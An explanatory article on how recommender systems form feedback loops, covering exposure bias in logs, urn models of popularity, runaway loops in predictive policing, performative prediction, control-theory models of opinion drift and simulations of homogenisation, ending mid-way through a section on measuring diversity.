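# Feedback loops and error amplification in recommender systems: echo chambers and models trained on other models' outputs

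## What a feedback loop in a recommender system is

A recommender system is software that chooses or ranks items such as posts, videos, songs, products or advertisements by predicting how a user will respond to them. Social media feeds, the "up next" queue on a video site and the suggestions in an online shop all use one. Engineers train these systems on records of what users did, and what users did depends partly on what an earlier version showed them. A feedback loop here is a cycle in which a model's outputs change the data that engineers later use to train that model or another one.

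A feedback loop can reinforce an error. If a system underrates a song, few people hear it and few play it, and the data then seem to confirm that the song is dull. A loop can also correct an error, depending on the details of the system.

### How a recommender works

LinkedIn's paper *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava et al., 2026) describes a model that ranks feed posts for a network of 1.2 billion members. When a member opens the feed, the system gathers candidate posts from several sources, typically about 500 in total. The model then estimates separately how likely the member is to like each post, comment on it, share it, or stay on it for longer than a set time. The system combines these probabilities into one score, using weights chosen by LinkedIn, and sorts the posts by score. In an invented example, a post with a 10% chance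 of a like (weight 1) and a 2% chance of a comment (weight 5) would score 0.10 × 1 + 0.02 × 5 = 0.2. Some business rules then adjust the order.

The system logs what the member does while scrolling. Clicks, plays, purchases and viewing time are called implicit feedback because the platform records them without asking for a rating. Each post shown in the feed becomes a training example, labeled with the member's actions on it. LinkedIn keeps every example with a click and a random tenth of those without one. Its engineers update the model daily on the newest interactions, and the cycle repeats.

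Other platforms have the same basic loop but run it at different speeds. X published its feed code in January 2026, and according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, that system also ranks posts by the predicted probability of engagement. *TAGR* (2026) describes a live-stream advertising system at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, that trains continually on a stream of requests and responses and periodically deploys the updated model to users.

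Popularity is both an input to these systems and a result of them. Hertel and colleagues removed about 80% of the old model's hand-built features without loss, but they had to keep the counts of how popular each post already was. Those counts improved the prediction of long viewing by 2.5% on a standard accuracy measure. Because earlier rankings helped produce the counts, using them can lead to popularity bias, the tendency to recommend already popular items more than users' own tastes warrant.

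### What the log leaves out

Nobody can click on an item that never reached their screen. *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback* (2019) puts this as a small formula. Let O be 1 if the user was exposed to the item and 0 otherwise, and let R be 1 if the item is relevant to the user. The click Y is then

Y = O × R

and only Y appears in the log. A click reveals that both conditions held. The absence of a click could mean that the user saw the item and passed over it, or that the user never saw it. If exposure and relevance are independent for a given user and item, the probability of a click is the product of the two probabilities, and the ranking by clicks can reverse the ranking by taste. An item that would suit 80% of users but reaches 10% of them gets clicks from 8%. One that would suit 20% and reaches half gets clicks from 10%.

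Liang, McInerney and colleagues (2015) argue in *Modeling User Exposure in Recommendation* that many items in large catalogues go unclicked because the user never saw them. Many older methods nonetheless treated every unclicked item as one the user disliked. Their example is a devoted Radiohead listener who hasn't played several of the band's tracks. Those tracks are probably good recommendations, yet a naive method counts them as evidence that the listener dislikes the band. A missing click is also stronger evidence in some circumstances than in others. If a New Yorker has never visited a particular restaurant in New York, that is some evidence about their tastes, but never having visited one in Las Vegas is almost none.

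*Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) points out that a recommender's earlier estimate of an item's appeal determines its place in the list and which users see it, as well as whether it is shown at all. An item's logged click rate therefore combines the effects of its appeal, its exposure, its creator's existing audience and the period in which it circulated.

In *From Waste to Discovery*, Fan, Meng and colleagues (2026) studied the video feed of Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, where the ranking model scores hundreds of candidates for each request, many of which the user never sees. Categories that a user had not encountered recently made up only 6.2% of what the feed showed. The model predicted 14.7% more clicks than users made in those unfamiliar categories, compared with 4.2% more in familiar ones. The researchers attribute this to the model falling back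 on the average of people who already like a category when it lacks evidence about how this user responds to it.

Thin data can cause a system to overrate an item as well as underrate it. When the system shows an overrated item, users ignore it, and the log soon contains evidence that the prediction was too high. But the system doesn't show an underrated item, so it never collects the evidence that would correct the error.

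A recommender only partly determines what people see. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) audited six months of logs from a mobile news app whose readers could also reach articles through search, notifications, category tabs and headline modules. When a reader had a recommendation list for the day, the clicked article was on it 11.29% of the time, compared with 9.13% for lists drawn at random from the same day's pool. The recommender did better than chance, but most clicks could not be traced to it. The logs record which lists the system generated, but not whether the reader looked at them before clicking. The feedback loop in an app like this is only partial, because much of the behaviour that returns as training data has other causes.

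### Two songs and two rounds of retraining

Suppose songs A and B are equally good, meaning that half of the people who come across either one will play it. Before the recommender starts, A has 55 plays and B has 45, by chance. In each round, the recommender shows one song to each of 1,000 listeners, dividing the showings in proportion to the square of each song's play count. Squaring is a simple stand-in for any ranking rule that gives the leading song a larger share of showings than its share of plays.

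| Stage | Showings (A / B) | New plays (A / B) | Total plays (A / B) | A's share of all plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | none | 55 / 45 | 55% |
| After round 1 | 599 / 401 | 300 / 200 | 355 / 245 | 59% |
| After round 2 | 677 / 323 | 339 / 161 | 694 / 406 | 63% |

The lead has grown from ten plays to 288, even though listeners played each song half the time, just as they would have without a recommender.

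The outcome depends heavily on the rule for allocating showings. If the system allocates them in proportion to plays, A gets 550 and B gets 450, the new plays split 275 to 225, and A's share stays at 55% on average. If the system shows only the leader, B stays at 45 plays forever. What the engineers count also matters. Dividing plays by showings in the table gives a rate of about 50% for both songs, which shows that they are equal. This doesn't work under the leader-only rule, because B has no showings to divide by.

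### Three routes from one model's output to another's training data

In the song example, a single system takes in its own output. A model can also take in the output of a different model, perhaps one belonging to another company. The model that produces the output is usually called the upstream model, and the model that uses it is called the downstream model.

The most familiar way for one recommender to influence another is through people's behaviour. A video app recommends a song, some users search for it on a music service, and the music service's recommender trains on those searches. The two companies exchange no data and may not know that their systems are linked, which makes faults hard to trace.

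In a second route, one model computes a label or a feature (an input variable) for another without going through the user's behaviour. LinkedIn's ranker takes in a numerical summary of each member's profile, which a small fine-tuned language model produces and refreshes daily. Hertel and colleagues found that these summaries helped most for members with fewer than ten recorded actions, where accuracy rose by more than 2%. But the ranker has the least behavioural data on these members to offset a mistaken summary. Models can also supply labels. In Kuaishou's advertising system, as *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (2026) describes it, logs of the advertisements that users saw were too limited for training towards revenue. A separate reward model therefore estimates the value of advertisements, including where the user gave no explicit response, and the downstream model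 learns from these predictions instead of users' actual reactions.

The last route is through content that language models now write, such as posts, product descriptions and articles. Recommenders rank this content, and developers train new language models on it. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Stoecker, Bayer and Weber, 2025) cites work in which recommenders that learned from AI-generated content amplified source bias, a tendency to rank machine-written text above human-written text. Successive language models trained on machine-written text may also lose quality or variety, which is called model collapse.

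### Five kinds of feedback loop

The three routes differ in what carries the output. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts loops by the part of the system that a decision changes. It treats a prediction system as a chain in which a person arrives with certain real characteristics, the system measures some features of that person, a model predicts from those features, a decision follows, and an outcome enters the data.

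They illustrated the five loops by simulating a platform with 1,000 users in two groups and a single item, such as a video. Each user's true interest in the item is a number between 0 and 1. The recommender estimates it from past clicks, shows the item if the estimate exceeds 0.5, and retrains after each round. In the simulations of the sampling, individual and outcome loops, average interest was 0.7 in group 1 and 0.3 in group 2.

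- Sampling loop: the decision changes who uses the system. In the simulation, users who did not get the recommendation left, and newcomers tended to come from whichever group was already larger. Group 2 fell from 504 users to 89 after 10,000 steps.
- Individual loop: the decision changes the person. Users' interest moved towards the item when the system recommended it and away when it did not, and interests ended up polarised, very high in group 1 and very low in group 2.
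- Feature loop: the decision changes what the system measures about a person, whose real interests stay the same. Viewing history is an example, since it depends on what the recommender offered. Here the loop did good. The simulation began by underestimating group 2's interest by 0.2, and fresh observations had removed the error after 50,000 steps.
- ML model loop (ML stands for machine learning): the decision determines which examples enter the training data. The platform learned a user's response only if it had shown the item. Its predictions soon became accurate for group 1 and stayed poor for group 2 much longer, though they did improve in the end, because noise in the measurements occasionally caused the system to show the item to someone in group 2.
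- Outcome loop: the decision changes the response itself, as when a prominent position attracts clicks from people with little interest. A recommendation raised the chance of a click by 20% and its absence lowered the chance by 20%. Predictions settled about 0.2 above true interest in group 1 and 0.2 below it in group 2.

The song example is mainly an ML model loop. Pagan and colleagues rule out this type of loop when an example would have entered the training data whatever the system decided. Stoecker and colleagues add that the system's influence on which data are collected also distorts testing, because engineers often evaluate a new model on a log that the old one shaped.

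These results follow from rules the researchers wrote into the simulation. The individual loop polarises users because the simulated users drift towards whatever the system's decision implies, but the simulation doesn't show whether real people do so. The classification still helps distinguish loops that look identical in a log. Rising clicks on a topic may mean that users have come to care about it (an individual loop) or only that the topic now sits at the top of the page (an outcome loop). Several loops can run at once, since one recommendation may alter a person's taste, raise the chance of a click and add a row to the training data.

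### Filter bubbles, echo chambers and four separate claims

The political debate about recommenders developed around two metaphors, "filter bubble" and "echo chamber". The internet activist Eli Pariser coined "filter bubble" and popularised it in a 2011 book of that name. In an interview with The Marginalian (2011), Pariser defined it as "the personal universe of information that you live in online", which personalised filters assemble for each user. The best-known illustration, which Pariser repeated in WNYC Studios' *The Filter Bubble*, is of two people who searched for "BP" during the company's oil spill. One found news of the spill and its environmental consequences, and the other found investment information. "Echo chamber" is an older term, which the law scholar Cass Sunstein popularised in 2001.

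Many writers use "echo chamber" and "filter bubble" interchangeably. *Communicative Feedback Loops in the Digital Society* notes that work on echo chambers tends to stress psychology and people's own choices, while work on filter bubbles deals almost entirely with algorithms. Following that division, "filter bubble" from here on means a narrowed range of information that results from an algorithm's selections for one person. An echo chamber is a setting in which people mostly meet views like their own and hear them repeated, whether or not an algorithm is the cause. For example, a private messaging group of like-minded friends can be an echo chamber without a recommender.

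Researchers have not agreed on what "filter bubble" and "echo chamber" mean. *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) collects five verbal definitions of the filter bubble and three incompatible ways of measuring it, including the share of a person's news visits that go to sites of the opposite political slant and the average slant of the videos that YouTube recommends. *A systematic review of echo chamber research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers 129 studies and traces differences in their results to how they measured echo chambers and where they looked. Much of the confusion goes away once we separate four claims that these metaphors combine.

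One claim is that a recommender narrows what each person consumes, reducing individual diversity. Another is that it makes different people's consumption more alike, which is called homogenisation. Neither implies the other. If a service moves every listener from one favourite genre to the same ten chart-topping genres, each person's listening becomes broader while listeners become more similar. If it sends each listener deeper into a different niche, the reverse happens. Evidence for the first claim also depends on whether one measures recommendations or clicks. In Park's news app, readers' clicks were more concentrated in a few categories than the recommender's lists were, so some of the narrowing happened after the recommender had generated the lists.

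The third claim is about exposure to opposing views. Someone can watch only cookery videos without being politically isolated, or read news on dozens of topics from only one side. An app's topic categories, such as sport or business, therefore can't show whether people see opposing views. Park drew no conclusions about polarisation because the data had no reliable labels for ideology.

The fourth claim, that recommendations change attitudes, needs the most evidence. Stray and colleagues break it into a circle of three causal links: what people engage with affects what the system shows them, what they see affects what they think, and what they think affects what they engage with next. The recommender's design sets only the first link. In 2023 they judged that each link probably exists in some form, with effects that may be small or depend on context. They also judged that no study had measured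 all three consistently enough to show that they form a loop. People's attitudes also may not match what they read. Stray and colleagues cite a finding that visitors to white supremacist websites were twice as likely as Yahoo News readers to also visit the *New York Times* site within the month.

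## Mathematical models: when a loop amplifies a bias and when it dies out

In the two-song example, the outcome depended on the rule for allocating showings. Mathematical models reduce a platform to a few rules about software and people, so researchers can derive exactly how the outcome after many rounds depends on those rules.

### An urn with two equally good songs

Picture an urn that holds one ball for every play a song has received, with a different colour for each song. The system draws a ball to decide which song the next listener hears, and the new play adds another ball of that colour. In the classic version, the Pólya urn, every ball has the same chance of coming out. Gottfried and Grosskinsky (2023), in *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback*, analyse a wider family. If songs A and B have n_A and n_B plays, and an exponent q sets the strength of the feedback,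 then one common rule is

probability that A gets the next play = n_A^q / (n_A^q + n_B^q)

Suppose each song starts with one play and song A happens to get the next one. If A keeps getting played, its chance of getting another play rises as follows.

| Plays so far (A / B) | q = ½ | q = 1 | q = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 / 1 | 59% | 67% | 80% |
| 3 / 1 | 63% | 75% | 90% |
| 4 / 1 | 67% | 80% | 94% |

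A has a 25% chance of winning all three of these draws with the weakest feedback, 40% with the middle one and 68% with the strongest. In the long run, the three rules produce quite different outcomes.

- When q is below 1, exposure grows less than proportionally with past plays, and both songs end up with half the plays wherever they started. This can take a very long time. At q = 0.9, halving A's lead in share takes about a thousand times as many plays.
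- When q equals 1, exposure is proportional to past plays. The shares settle, but chance picks the value. From one play each, every final split is equally likely. From the 55 and 45 plays in the earlier example, A's final share would fall between about 45% and 65% in 95% of runs, if the songs gained plays one at a time.
- When q is above 1, one song gets every play from some point on. At q = 2, once A has won the first draw, there is a 54% chance that B never gets another play.

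Early luck matters most for new items. Gottfried and Grosskinsky report that with q above 1, the chance that a song with less than half the initial plays wins everything shrinks exponentially as the initial number of plays grows. Even when one song is better, the winner is partly random, so strong feedback can lock in the worse song.

Listeners in this urn model play whatever is drawn, regardless of their own tastes. *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (Fleder and Hosanagar, 2009) adds individual preferences. In its model, a shopper without a recommendation would choose product A over product B with probability p. The shop always recommends whichever product has sold more so far, and the shopper accepts the recommendation with probability r. A's market share then settles at p(1 − r) + r if A stays in the lead, or at p(1 − r) if B does.

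For two equally attractive products and r = 0.5, the winner ends up with 75% of sales, compared with 100% if shoppers always followed the recommendation. With p = 0.7 and r = 0.5, A ends at either 85% or 35%, and the product shoppers like less comes out ahead in about 27% of runs. If shoppers have a strong preference and the recommender has little influence (p = 0.9, r = 0.25), A always ends at 93%. The recommender still increases the leader's share, but shoppers' independent choices limit how large it can get.

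This result assumes that people accept recommendations at a constant rate, whatever the product. A shop could test that by showing recommendations to a random half of its customers and comparing the two groups' purchases of each product. The exponent q is harder to measure. An experimenter would have to give randomly chosen new songs extra plays in the system's records, then measure how later plays respond at many different play counts. Gottfried and Grosskinsky concede that feedback functions "can barely be measured in real systems".

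### The same urn in predictive policing

The same mathematics applies when the "items" are neighbourhoods. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models software that uses crime records to decide where police should patrol. In the simplest case, one officer visits one of two areas, A or B, each day. The probability of visiting an area equals its share of past recorded incidents, and new incidents can be recorded only in the area visited.

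If crime is equally common in both areas, this is a Pólya urn that runs slowly, because a day without an incident adds no ball. The split of patrols settles at a random value that depends on the initial records, and further records do not correct it to an even split. If an officer encounters crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, the outcome is worse, because B eventually gets all the patrols. Equal numbers of visits yield slightly more records in B, which attract more visits, and nothing in the model counteracts this. A recommender with proportional exposure would likewise end up showing only one song, even if that song was only marginally better. With q = ½, the same two rates would lead to a split of about 45% to 55%.

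Residents' reports weaken the loop because they arrive whether or not an officer is present. In the example above, if the software gives equal weight to these reports and to incidents that officers discover, the paper's formula gives B 53.6% of patrols, compared with its 52.4% share of crime. The error grows as the areas become less alike. Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn model with data from Oakland, California, where the busier of two areas should have received 56.7% of patrols, based on estimates of drug use. When the model used only incidents that officers discovered, that area's share went to 100%.

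Their correction discards some records. Suppose officers go to A on 90 days out of 100 and to B on 10, and encounter crime on a tenth of their visits to either. They log nine incidents in A and one in B. The software drops each record from A with probability 90% and each record from B with probability 10%, which leaves an average of 0.9 from each area. More generally, if x is the share of visits to A, the chance of adding a record from either area is x(1 − x) times that area's crime rate. Because x(1 − x) is the same for both areas, the patrol pattern doesn't affect the ratio of records added, and the urn converges to the true ratio of the crime rates.

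The researchers then applied this filter to the input of PredPol, a commercial policing program, in 300 simulated year-long runs. The predictions varied widely from run to run without the filter, but with it they fluctuated around the correct split, though still with some noise. A related method from survey statistics keeps every record but weights it by the inverse of the chance of collecting it. In a recommender, that chance depends on the item's propensity, the probability that the system would show it to a given user. Neither method can recover anything about an item with a propensity of zero.

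All of this assumes that both officers' discoveries and residents' reports reflect the true crime rate in each area. Ensign and colleagues point to considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime, and warn that the correction may fail if this assumption is false. Surveys asking residents about crimes they have suffered would provide an independent check. For a recommender, the equivalent assumption is that clicks per showing reflect an item's appeal, which engineers can check by randomising where and to whom the item appears.

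### When the user's interests change as well

The urn models keep tastes fixed, but *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) lets them change. It represents a single user's interest in each item as a number, which is higher for items the user likes more. The system chooses which items to show based on its own estimates of these numbers. The user is more likely to click on items of greater interest, and each response changes both the system's estimate and the user's interest. In the simulations, a click moved interest by a small amount specific to the item, and showing the item without a click moved it by the same amount in the opposite direction.

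The paper calls interest "degenerate" if it moves arbitrarily far from its starting point. In weak degeneracy, interest keeps reaching new extremes but may come back in between. In strong degeneracy, it moves away and never returns.

For an item that the system shows repeatedly, weak degeneracy requires only some level of interest above which a further rise is always possible and below which a further fall is always possible. A random walk with no drift meets this condition, so weak degeneracy can occur without any reinforcement. Strong degeneracy requires reinforcement. Interest must tend to rise by more than some fixed amount per step when it is already high and fall by more than that amount when it is low, and individual steps must be limited in size.

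The simplest version of the model shows where the boundary lies. Let

next interest = (1 + k) × current interest + b

If k is positive, interest moves exponentially away from the balance point −b/k, upwards or downwards, unless it starts exactly there. If k lies between −2 and 0, interest settles at that point. When b = 0 and interest starts at 1, it reaches about 9.8 after 24 showings if each showing strengthens it (k = 0.1), and falls to 0.08 if each showing weakens it (k = −0.1).

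When recommendations do feed a user's interests, the recommender's design affects how quickly those interests degenerate. Jiang and colleagues simulated 5,000 steps in which a system showed five items at a time from a catalogue of 100. Interests drifted slowest when the system picked items at random, faster when it had to learn from clicks, and faster still when it had perfect information about the user's current interests. Every system except the random one soon narrowed its selection to the five most strongly reinforced items. Better prediction sped up the drift in these simulations because an accurate system shows fewer items that the user will ignore.

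Exploration, which means deliberately showing some items of uncertain appeal to learn about them, usually slowed the drift. A method that tried every new item at least once did better than one that explored less thoroughly. But adding slight noise to the system with perfect knowledge made interests degenerate faster, because the system found items whose appeal grew more quickly than that of the items it originally favoured. Larger amounts of noise slowed the process again.

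A larger catalogue delayed degeneracy for the systems that explored but didn't prevent it, because a system that draws on a fixed catalogue forever must show at least one item infinitely often. If new items arrive at a steady rate, the system can limit how often it shows each one. In runs of 10,000 steps, a growing catalogue halted or nearly halted the drift under random selection and both learning methods, although the less exploratory method needed faster growth. Growth didn't help the systems with perfect knowledge, which kept showing the same items.

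The crucial assumption is that exposure pushes interests away from the middle. People who get bored with a topic, or whose interest returns to a stable level, would have a negative k. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that interest is hidden, so any test needs a good proxy. Clicks inside the feed are a poor proxy because the feed shapes them. A better test would randomly vary how often people see a topic, then track their interest over several months through surveys or their searches elsewhere.

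### Models that change what they predict

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies the loop from the perspective of an engineer who repeatedly retrains a model. It calls a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Recommendations are also performative if they affect what people later consume.

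Write θ for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that people produce once the model is in use. At each round, engineers find the parameters with the lowest average loss (a measure of prediction error) on the data from the previous model, and deploy the result. A model is performatively stable if retraining on its own data returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a unique stable point if

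ε < γ / β

- ε is the sensitivity of the data. If the parameters move by one unit, the distribution of data moves by at most ε. The measure is the "earth mover's distance", the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other.
- γ is the strong convexity of the loss, a lower limit on its curvature. A high γ means that the loss rises steeply as the parameters move away from their best values.
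- β is the joint smoothness of the loss, an upper limit on how fast its slope changes when the parameters or the data change.

For the loop to settle at a stable point, people's reaction to a change in the model must be weak compared with how firmly the data determine the best parameters. Each round multiplies the distance to that point by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is one half, ten rounds reduce the distance to about a thousandth of what it was.

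When people react strongly to a model's predictions, retraining may never settle on a stable model. For example, if an app predicts that a road will be clear, drivers may all take it and jam it. After retraining, the app predicts a jam, drivers stay away, and the road is clear. Perdomo and colleagues give an abstract example of this pattern, in which the prediction flips between 0 and 1 forever.

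The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that the guarantee no longer holds if any one of the three assumptions fails. The loss functions of large neural networks are generally not strongly convex in their parameters, so the theorem doesn't cover most modern recommenders, though they may still settle in practice. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) describes a way to avoid the sensitivity condition. Farina and Perdomo showed that certain learning algorithms produce a sequence of models that is approximately stable as a mixture, however the data change in response. The operator picks a model from the sequence at random instead of waiting for one model to settle.

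A stable point is not necessarily a good one. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin, and the example can be adapted to clicks. Suppose a video site has two equally common kinds of video, and users would click on 70% of one kind and 30% of the other. The site displays its predicted click rates, and for every percentage point by which a prediction differs from 50%, the actual rate moves a quarter of a point in the same direction. For the more popular kind, the first model predicts 70%, and displaying this raises the actual rate to 75%. The next model predicts 75%, which raises the rate to 76.25%, and the process settles at 76.7%, where the prediction matches the actual rate.

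The model with the lowest error, however, predicts 90% and 10% for the two kinds, and users then click on 80% and 20%. Its mean squared error is 0.170, compared with 0.179 at the stable point. Its predictions are too extreme, but they steer users harder and so make their behaviour more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds. Mean squared error does not measure whether users are better off than they were at 70% and 30%.

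The gap between the stable model and the best one can be much larger. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which the only stable point is the model with the highest error. When ε lies between γ/2β and γ/β, retraining converges reliably to that model. However, Perdomo and colleagues prove that if the loss changes at a rate of at most L as the data change, the stable and best models are at most 2Lε/γ apart, so they nearly coincide when people react weakly.

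The theory assumes that the same model always produces the same data, whatever users saw before. This excludes habits and lasting changes of taste like those in Jiang and colleagues' model. A platform could check this assumption by bringing back an old model after a year to see whether the old behaviour returns. It could estimate ε by giving slightly different models to random groups of users and measuring how far their behaviour diverges.

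### Recommenders as control systems

Control theory is the branch of engineering behind thermostats and autopilots. Engineers model how a system responds to inputs, then design a controller that keeps it in a desired state. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) applies this approach to users, creators and the recommender together. Each has an internal state, such as a user's opinion or a creator's decision to stay on the platform, that changes in response to the others.

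Their simplest model is a version of Pagan and colleagues' individual loop, with an opinion x between 0 and 1. After seeing content with stance r, the user's new opinion is

(1 − α)x + αr

where α is the influence of a single recommendation. A recommender that seeks engagement shows content at 1 to anyone above 0.5 and content at 0 to everyone else. With α = 0.1, two people who start at 0.55 and 0.45 reach about 0.84 and 0.16 after ten steps, and they continue towards the extremes. De Pasquale and colleagues then replace a fifth of the recommendations with content of random stance, which stops the drift short of the end points. The effect is modest, though: by the same arithmetic, the first person's opinion would hover around 0.9. In their simulations, more random content reduced polarisation and also engagement.

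This model has no force that pulls people back to their own convictions. Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, add one. Their users respond to recommendations, to their neighbours in a social network and to their own opinions on related topics, but they remain anchored to inner beliefs. The platform chooses recommendations by balancing several goals over an indefinite period. It gains from matching users' opinions, and pays penalties for polarisation, for shifting opinions from where they would otherwise have settled, for strong recommendations and for treating neighbours differently. The optimal recommender is stable if

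drift penalty + polarisation penalty > (engagement weight)² / (4 × penalty on strong recommendations)

When the weights vary between users or topics, the condition uses the largest engagement weight and the smallest penalties. Because the engagement weight is squared, doubling it quadruples the penalties needed. For example, if the penalty on strong recommendations is 1, the other two penalties must add up to more than 1 when the engagement weight is 2, and more than 4 when it is 4.

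If a platform rewards engagement too heavily, opinions in the model can grow without limit even though users are anchored, and there may be no optimal recommendation. Mariano and Frasca examine these failures further in *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026). Unlimited growth is partly an artefact of the mathematics, which puts no bound on how extreme an opinion or a recommendation can be, whereas a real platform's catalogue sets a limit.

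Creators leaving a platform can also create a feedback loop. De Pasquale and colleagues give an example with two groups of 100 users each who like creator 1, and a group of 10 who like creator 2. A recommender that shows everyone their favourite gives creator 2 only 4.8% of the exposure. If creators tend to quit when they get less than 10%, creator 2 leaves, and the value of the small group's best option falls from 0.9 to 0.2. The recommender predicts everyone's tastes perfectly but does not account for creator 2 leaving.

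A minimum level of exposure for every creator would keep creator 2, but it would also force the system to promote a third creator whom hardly anyone likes. A minimum that scales with how much users value each creator avoids this. To meet such targets over time, the system can use a proportional controller, which raises the scores of under-exposed creators in proportion to their shortfall. For a creator who should have had 500 showings by midweek, the boost is twice as large at 400 showings as at 450.

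De Pasquale and colleagues say that major obstacles to this approach include the lack of validated models of user behaviour and of data that follow the same people over time. The opinion models assume that people move towards what they see and that engagement grows with agreement. The researchers themselves note that people sometimes engage with content because it offends them, which would contradict the second assumption. Testing the first would require a long experiment that randomly assigns people to different recommendations and surveys their opinions. The experiment would also have to continue after the recommendations return to normal, to show whether, and how quickly, opinions drift back to an anchor.

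## Simulations of recommenders retrained on the choices they shaped

The urn and control models reduce a recommender to a single rule. Researchers can also run real recommendation software on simulated users and retrain it on what those users choose. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 articles and divided them into empirical studies, which use data from real people, and simulations, which generate their own data. A simulation can cover years of retraining without access to a platform, but every simulated choice follows a rule that the researchers wrote or delegated to another model.

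### One simulated loop, step by step

Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, used a simple design. They started from MovieLens 1M, a public set of about a million film ratings by 6,040 people, and repeated these steps 20 times:

1. Train a recommender on 80% of the ratings.
2. Generate a list of recommended films for every user.
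3. Let each simulated user pick from the list. The chance of a pick is proportional to e^(α × rank), where α is a negative number, so users favour films near the top. If α were −0.1, the first film would be about two and a half times as likely as the tenth.
4. Estimate the star rating the user would give, based on the user's past ratings, the film's average and some random noise.
5. Add the new rating to the data, unless the user has already rated that film.

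The simulations used three recommenders. One recommends the most popular films each user has not yet rated, another relies on users with similar ratings, and the third, BPR, learns a numerical profile of each user and film. With all three, the average popularity of the recommended films rose over the rounds. The share of the catalogue that appeared in anyone's list shrank, most clearly for BPR, which had started with a fairly wide range.

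The mix of genres in users' records also changed over time. The records of women, who made up 28% of users and supplied a quarter of the ratings, changed more than men's. The two groups grew more alike, mainly because women's records moved towards the original population average, which men's ratings dominated.

Some of this follows from the design. The simulated users choose by position alone, so they have no tastes with which to resist a bad list. Mansoury and colleagues also give a short derivation. If recommended items are on average θ more popular than the items in a dataset of size D, then adding K picks raises the average popularity of the data by

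K × θ / (D + K)

With a million ratings, 6,040 new picks and θ = 1,000, one round adds about 6. The derivation assumes that θ is positive in every round, which amounts to assuming popularity bias. It explains how the bias accumulates, but whether a given recommender has the bias must be measured. Mansoury and colleagues also note that the drift is in the system's record of people's tastes, and that the tastes themselves may not have changed.

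### Simulated users with tastes of their own

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulates 100 users choosing from a growing catalogue. Each item has a fixed true value to each user, so users can end up worse off. Users know most of this value in advance. In each round, a user picks the item with the highest known value after multiplying it by rank^(−0.8), which represents limited attention. To be chosen over the item in first place, an item in tenth place must have more than six times its known value.

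To measure homogenisation, they used the Jaccard index, which for two users u and v is

J(u, v) = number of items both consumed / number of items either consumed

Two people who have each consumed ten items, five of them in common, score 5/15, or 0.33. Some overlap is desirable, since people with similar tastes should end up with similar items. Chaney and colleagues therefore compared each recommender with an "ideal" one that has access to everyone's true values.

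In the simulations, recommenders trained only once made users slightly too similar, but users then drifted back to the ideal level of similarity. When retrained in each of 90 rounds, all four realistic recommenders made users more alike than the ideal one did, without a corresponding gain in value. The users who got the least value were generally the most homogenised.

Comparing a recommender trained once with one trained repeatedly isolates the effect of the feedback loop. The first recommender's behavior comes from the algorithm and its original data, and the difference between the two comes from the second's retraining on its own results.

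The finding has held up in part. In *T-RECS*, Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the simulation from its published description, ran it 400 times per recommender and obtained qualitatively similar results. A companion paper, *Simulation as Experiment* (Winecoff, Sun and colleagues, 2021), reported that replicating this and one other simulation took months, and that one early misreading had reversed some of the results. Chaney and colleagues had compared each user with the user the recommender currently rated most similar, but the replicators at first paired users by their true tastes. The difference was one line among hundreds of lines of code, and it made two of the recommenders appear to homogenise users less than the ideal one.

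Both ways of pairing users are reasonable, but a recommender tends to show similar lists to users it measures as similar, so pairing them by that measure selects the pairs most likely to overlap. Chaney and colleagues avoided this problem by also pairing users at random, and again every recommender except the random one made users more alike than the ideal one did. The claim that users as a whole converge is therefore better supported than the claim about pairs of similar users.

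### Two years of simulated shopping and listening

*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) presents the most detailed recent simulation. It uses implicit feedback instead of star ratings and lets people consume the same thing repeatedly, as they do with groceries and music. One dataset contains Amazon purchases by 1,021 US volunteers, covering 1,448 items, which seem to be product categories rather than individual products, judging by examples such as "coffee". The other contains the listening histories of 366 users of the music service Last.fm, covering 9,254 artists.

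The simulation trains and tunes the recommender on the first six months of real records, then runs for 24 monthly rounds. Each day, a simulated user makes as many purchases or plays as the real person did on that date. For each one, the user follows the recommender with probability η (the adoption rate) and picks from its top 20 items, favouring those with higher scores. Otherwise the user chooses independently. At the end of each month, the recommender retrains on the accumulated choices.

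Barlacchi and colleagues tried adoption rates of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, with five runs of each configuration, and compared eight recommenders:

- ItemKNN suggests items similar to those a person has already consumed.
- BPR and NeuMF learn numerical profiles of users and items.
- NGCF, SpectralCF and SGL treat users and items as a network.
- DeepFM and DCN-V2 also use details about people and items, such as age or product category.

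They measured diversity with the Gini coefficient. If a person has consumed item i a total of wᵢ times, then

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |wᵢ − wⱼ| / (2d²w̄)

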